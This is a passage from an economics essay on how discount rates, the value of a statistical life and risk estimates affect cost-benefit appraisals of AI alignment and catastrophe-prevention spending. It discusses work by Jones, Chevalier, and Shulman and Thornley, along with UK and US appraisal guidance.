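How the program is classified matters even more. Moving it from the 2026 review's standard rates to the social insurance rates adds a third to its value at 20 years and doubles it at 50, although much alignment work may not qualify for the latter.

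The discount rate depends on classification in the United States too. An agency that regulates AI developers reports results at both 3% and 7%. An agency that pays for alignment research is running a federal program, so Circular A-94 applies. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored that circular's 1992 text, including its base rate of 7%. A research grant would therefore probably get the lowest values in the table.

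OMB built the 2023 schedule with Newell and Pizer's simulation method. The forward rate eventually falls to 1.1%, but the decline starts so late that, for a program beginning in 2026, it adds nothing to the present value of benefits 50 years away and 12% to the present value of benefits 100 years away.

Much of the danger from AI may come before any of these declines begins. In a 2022 survey, machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. Forecasts made in 2026 are generally earlier, with much of the risk falling within the next 30 years. If the program's benefit has a 60% chance of arriving in year 10, a 30% chance of arriving in year 30 and a 10% chance of arriving in year 100, it is worth £535 million at a flat 3.5%. The old Green Book decline raises that value by about £2 million, while a flat 3% raises it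 by £40 million.

Declining rates matter more to someone who counts all the years that follow a prevented extinction. For a constant yearly benefit that starts in year 21 and never ends, the old Green Book steps add 16% to the value, assuming the last rate continues forever. At the health rates, the corresponding steps add 26%. These increases are useful but far smaller than the multiples that Weitzman's argument produces for a single benefit centuries away.

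### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tried to calculate the right amount to spend on safety, rather than the value of one program. He starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. He also notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

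In the model, people spend a period, ten years in the baseline, dividing their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. Without safety spending, the chance of extinction is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. One year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, a second year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains, and so on.

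The $10 million is about 180 times yearly consumption per person. An average American of 40 has about 40 years left, and will have 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the figure to 135 years of consumption. He then multiplies it by 0.99 for each of the 10 years of waiting, which leaves 122. His baseline gives no weight to future generations.

In slightly different notation from Jones's, the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, satisfies

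(1 − k)^(−Ts) = −T ln(1 − k) × φ × p × D × W × (1 − s)²

T is the number of years until the danger, p is the initial risk, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and k is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP eliminates. D is the discount factor, and W is the value of a remaining life, measured in years of consumption. As spending rises, the left side rises because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and the right side falls because people who consume less value each extra dollar more. With Jones's baseline numbers, the two sides are equal when s is 15.8%.

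Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
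| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

For the last row, Jones assumed a future generation as large as the present one, with lives worth twice as much because its members are newborns rather than 40-year-olds. This triples the value of avoiding extinction.

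Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In a Stanford article about the work, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

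### A problem with the baseline

By a simple calculation, the baseline level of spending costs more than the risk reduction is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 per person. It reduces the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life, even before discounting.

The equation seems to mix two units of time. Raising spending by 1% of GDP for ten years buys ten years of extra safety work, and the factor T on the right side includes all of it. But people also consume less for ten years, and the equation includes only one year of that loss. If T multiplies the cost as well, T cancels out of the right side.

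With this correction, the baseline recommends no spending at all, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. The table shows the corrected results for a danger ten years away, at three discount rates:

| Initial risk | Jones's rate, about 1% | 3.5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 8.3% of GDP | 5.6% | 1.9% |
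| 10% | 15.8% of GDP | 13.2% | 9.6% |

The figures for a 10% risk match those Jones's original equation gives for 1%. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. His case for very large spending therefore still holds at the probabilities many AI researchers give. It does not hold at the 1% he chose as a cautious baseline, unless safety spending works better than he assumed. Most of his simulated cases, with risks of 2% or less, would probably not justify any spending either.

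In the corrected table, the effect of discounting depends on the level of risk. Raising the discount rate from about 1% to 7% reduces the best level of spending by about two fifths at a 10% risk and by more than three quarters at a 5% risk. The reduction is larger at 5% because that case is closer to the point at which spending stops being worthwhile. At a 1% risk, spending isn't worthwhile at any discount rate in the table.

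Jones's low discount rate is defensible because the factor of 0.99 applies to the welfare of people who would otherwise die, which makes it more like the Treasury's 1.5% rate for health than its 3% rate for money. At 1.5%, the answer for a 10% risk would fall from 15.8% to 15.3%.

### What societies actually pay

In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's work, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly against the danger but criticizes how Jones values life. Agencies infer the value of a life from small individual risks, such as car accidents, and Jones assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. People may not be willing to pay that much to prevent extinction.

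Chevalier tested this against asteroids, another danger that could kill a whole nation or everyone. By her rough estimate, recent American spending on asteroid defense has cost at most $3 billion and reduced the chance that an asteroid destroys the US population within ten years by 12 in a million. With 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at a cost of roughly $0.75 million each. Jones values a life at $7.5 million after ten years. At a tenth of that value, the optimal spending is zero even in his uncorrected baseline.

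Low spending does not prove that people place a low value on survival. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, and that this could be harder still for AI because the probability of disaster is a matter of opinion. The estimate based on asteroid spending also depends on her guess that the program halved the danger.

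She also points out that no country can keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself. If the United States pays for alignment research, other countries can enjoy the safety without contributing. If it slows its own AI development, others may take more risks to gain an economic advantage. A national government that counts only its own citizens will therefore spend less than the world as a whole should, whatever discount rate it uses.

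### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley examine a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one at about 1.85% per decade.

They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe kills at least five ninths of the world's population, this saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

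Shulman and Thornley then discount at 7% for ten years, as if the whole cost came at the start and the whole benefit at the end. That leaves a benefit of $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. They estimate that about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if later generations are given no weight.

They consider these assumptions very cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The larger reduction multiplies the benefit by 5, the higher value of life by 1.7, and the lower discount rate by less than 1.5.

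In the cautious version, the package would fail only if the discount rate exceeded 12%. A later benefit would lower that threshold. At 7%, the package would pass only if the benefit came within about 17 years, and at 3%, within 39 years.

The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That method is reasonable, but it yields only a guess. In Jones's far more pessimistic baseline, $400 billion reduces the risk of extinction by only about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. With that effect, Shulman and Thornley's benefit would shrink from $646 billion to about $31 billion.

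The calculation also values the package as a whole, which could have an average benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 even if many of its measures cost more than they are worth. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so we can infer little about their value from the total. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, an effect too small for any experiment to detect.

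### Which assumptions matter most

For a danger about ten years away, these changes show how strongly each input affects the benefit of safety spending:

| Input | Change | Benefit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 7% to 3% | 1.5 |
| Discount rate | 7% to 1% | 1.8 |
| Value of a life | $7 million to $11.8 million | 1.7 |
| Value of a life | $5 million to $15 million | 3 |
| Reduction in risk | 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points | 5 |
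| Initial risk, if spending removes a fixed share of it | 1% to 10% | 10 |

These inputs multiply one another, so doubling the discount factor increases the benefit as much as doubling the probability of catastrophe. Over ten years, the differences between official discount rates matter much less than the disagreement about that probability or about what research can achieve. But moving from 7% to 3% multiplies the benefit by nearly 7 over 50 years, and by 45 over 100 years.

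A government can set the discount rate, but how much alignment work reduces risk depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as whether a method that works on today's models will work on more capable ones. For near-term dangers, better evidence about those facts would improve the appraisal far more than another study of interest rates.

### Lives become more valuable as incomes rise

Both calculations hold the monetary value of saving a life constant. But people will pay more for safety as they get richer, so that value should rise with income, which offsets part of the discount.

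Freeman and Groom would build this rise into the price of health, and provisionally suggest a rate of about 2% a year. At that rate, lives worth £1 billion today would be worth £2.7 billion in 50 years. Discounted at the 2026 review's standard rates, that £2.7 billion has a present value of £677 million, compared with £251 million if the lives were still valued at £1 billion. Over 100 years, the present values are £563 million with the rise and £78 million without it.

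Even after this adjustment, the American 7% rate heavily discounts distant benefits. Lives worth £1 billion today would have a present value of £91 million if the program saved them in 50 years. Over ten years the adjustment is modest and would raise Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion to about $787 billion.

Rising values also weaken the argument for a declining rate. Suppose the value of a life is proportional to consumption raised to the power ε. With G as total growth in consumption over t years, as before, saving a life in year t is worth

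e^(−δt) × E[e^((ε − μ)G)]

times as much as saving one today. If ε equals μ, the growth term disappears. It then makes no difference how uncertain growth is or how long high and low growth last, and only pure time preference remains. If ε is smaller than μ, some of the discount for growth survives, and so does some of the decline.

This result matters for AI because a boom would raise the discount rate mainly through growth. If ε equals μ, a boom does not reduce the present value of preventing deaths, just as it does not reduce the value of preventing the loss of a fixed share of consumption when μ is 1.

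HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance lowers its health discount rate in steps from 1.5% to 1.286% and then 1.071%. Uncertain growth cannot justify those steps, because the health rate has no growth term. Uncertainty about the catastrophic-risk part of the rate might justify them, but the guidance lowers the health rate in the same proportions as the standard rate.

The value of ε is uncertain too. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to measure how willingness to pay for health varies with income before it sets a permanent figure. The provisional 2% also assumes that incomes keep growing. If a first AI disaster made people poorer, they could afford less protection against a second one, even though their lives would matter just as much.

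### A fixed budget

A higher present value does not necessarily bring a program more money. Freeman and Groom quote the Green Book's explanation that most proposals are funded from departmental budgets that ministers have already set. If a department has £100 million to spend, a lower discount rate can change which projects it chooses, but it does not increase the budget.

Suppose a department can afford either a flood barrier that brings £250 million of benefits in year 10 or alignment research that brings £750 million in year 50. Under the old Green Book rates, the barrier is worth £177 million and the research £148 million, so the department builds the barrier. At the 2026 review's standard rates, these values rise to £186 million and £189 million, so the department funds the research instead, leaving the people the barrier would have protected exposed to flooding.

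If the research would bring only £600 million, the lower rates raise its value from £118 million to £151 million, but the department still builds the barrier. The research is worth more than it costs at both sets of rates, yet it isn't funded at either. A program has to beat the best alternative use of the budget, and lowering the rate for every project also raises the value of many alternatives.

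For this reason, a special discount rate for one kind of project can shift more money than a general cut in the rate. At social insurance rates, £600 million in year 50 is worth £315 million today, well above the figure for the barrier.

A lower general rate can still increase total spending if ministers use present values when they set budgets. It can also lead to more regulation. A rule requiring AI companies to test their models takes little from a department's budget, so officials can recommend every rule whose benefits exceed its costs. Discount rates may therefore affect safety rules more directly than research grants.

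### Spending now or later

A funder can also invest the money and pay for alignment work later. A government that borrows can borrow less while it waits, which saves interest. Freeman and Groom report yields on inflation-linked British government bonds of 1.7% over ten years and 2.2% over 20. At those rates, £100 million would grow to £118 million in ten years or £155 million in 20.

Whether to spend on alignment work now or later depends on how much the money would grow in the meantime, how much safety a pound buys at each date, and how much of the danger remains by the later date. If spending at either date would prevent the same catastrophe, the social discount rate does not affect the choice, because the benefit arrives at the same time in both cases and the discount factor cancels.

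Suppose the risk is spread evenly over the next 30 years and research reduces it as soon as the money is spent. A funder who waits ten years can no longer affect the first third of the risk. If the money earns 1.7% a year in the meantime, each pound would have to buy 27% more safety in ten years than it does now to make up for the delay. At 7%, waiting would be better even if each pound bought up to 24% less.

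When returns are uncertain, Gollier's average of future values overstates the case for waiting if high returns come from AI progress that also brings the catastrophe forward. Suppose £100 million earns either 1% or 7% a year, with equal probability. In ten years it becomes either £110 million or £197 million, an average of £154 million. But if the AI progress behind the 7% return brings the catastrophe forward to year 8, the £197 million arrives too late. Only the £110 million is of any use, so the expected useful amount is £55 million, and spending £100 million today is better.

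The conclusion reverses if the danger in the fast world comes in year 15. The funder then has £197 million when the need is urgent and there is still time to act. But doubling the money may not double the safety, because new researchers need training and some experiments can't start until others finish.

Discounting also leaves out the value of keeping a choice open. Freeman and Groom say that extinction and other irreversible outcomes are better suited to real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to expand, change or abandon a project as information arrives. Irreversibility gives a funder a reason to wait, because money spent on a method that turns out to be useless can't be recovered, but also a reason to act before the danger arrives, because nobody can undo an extinction.

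Suppose a funder has £100 million, enough to develop one of two alignment methods, and only one of them will work on future systems. Choosing one now gives an even chance of success. If everyone will know in five years which method works, waiting is better unless more than half of the total risk falls within those five years. But if people can learn which method works only by doing the research, a funder who waits will have the same even chance later, after five years of risk.

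The best plan may then be to spend part of the money now. If a £20 million trial could identify the right method, the funder could run it, keep £80 million invested and later spend that money on the method. This works only if the £80 million is enough to finish the job and the trial produces results well before the danger arrives. The trial is also worth much less if AI systems change so quickly that its results no longer apply to the systems that matter.
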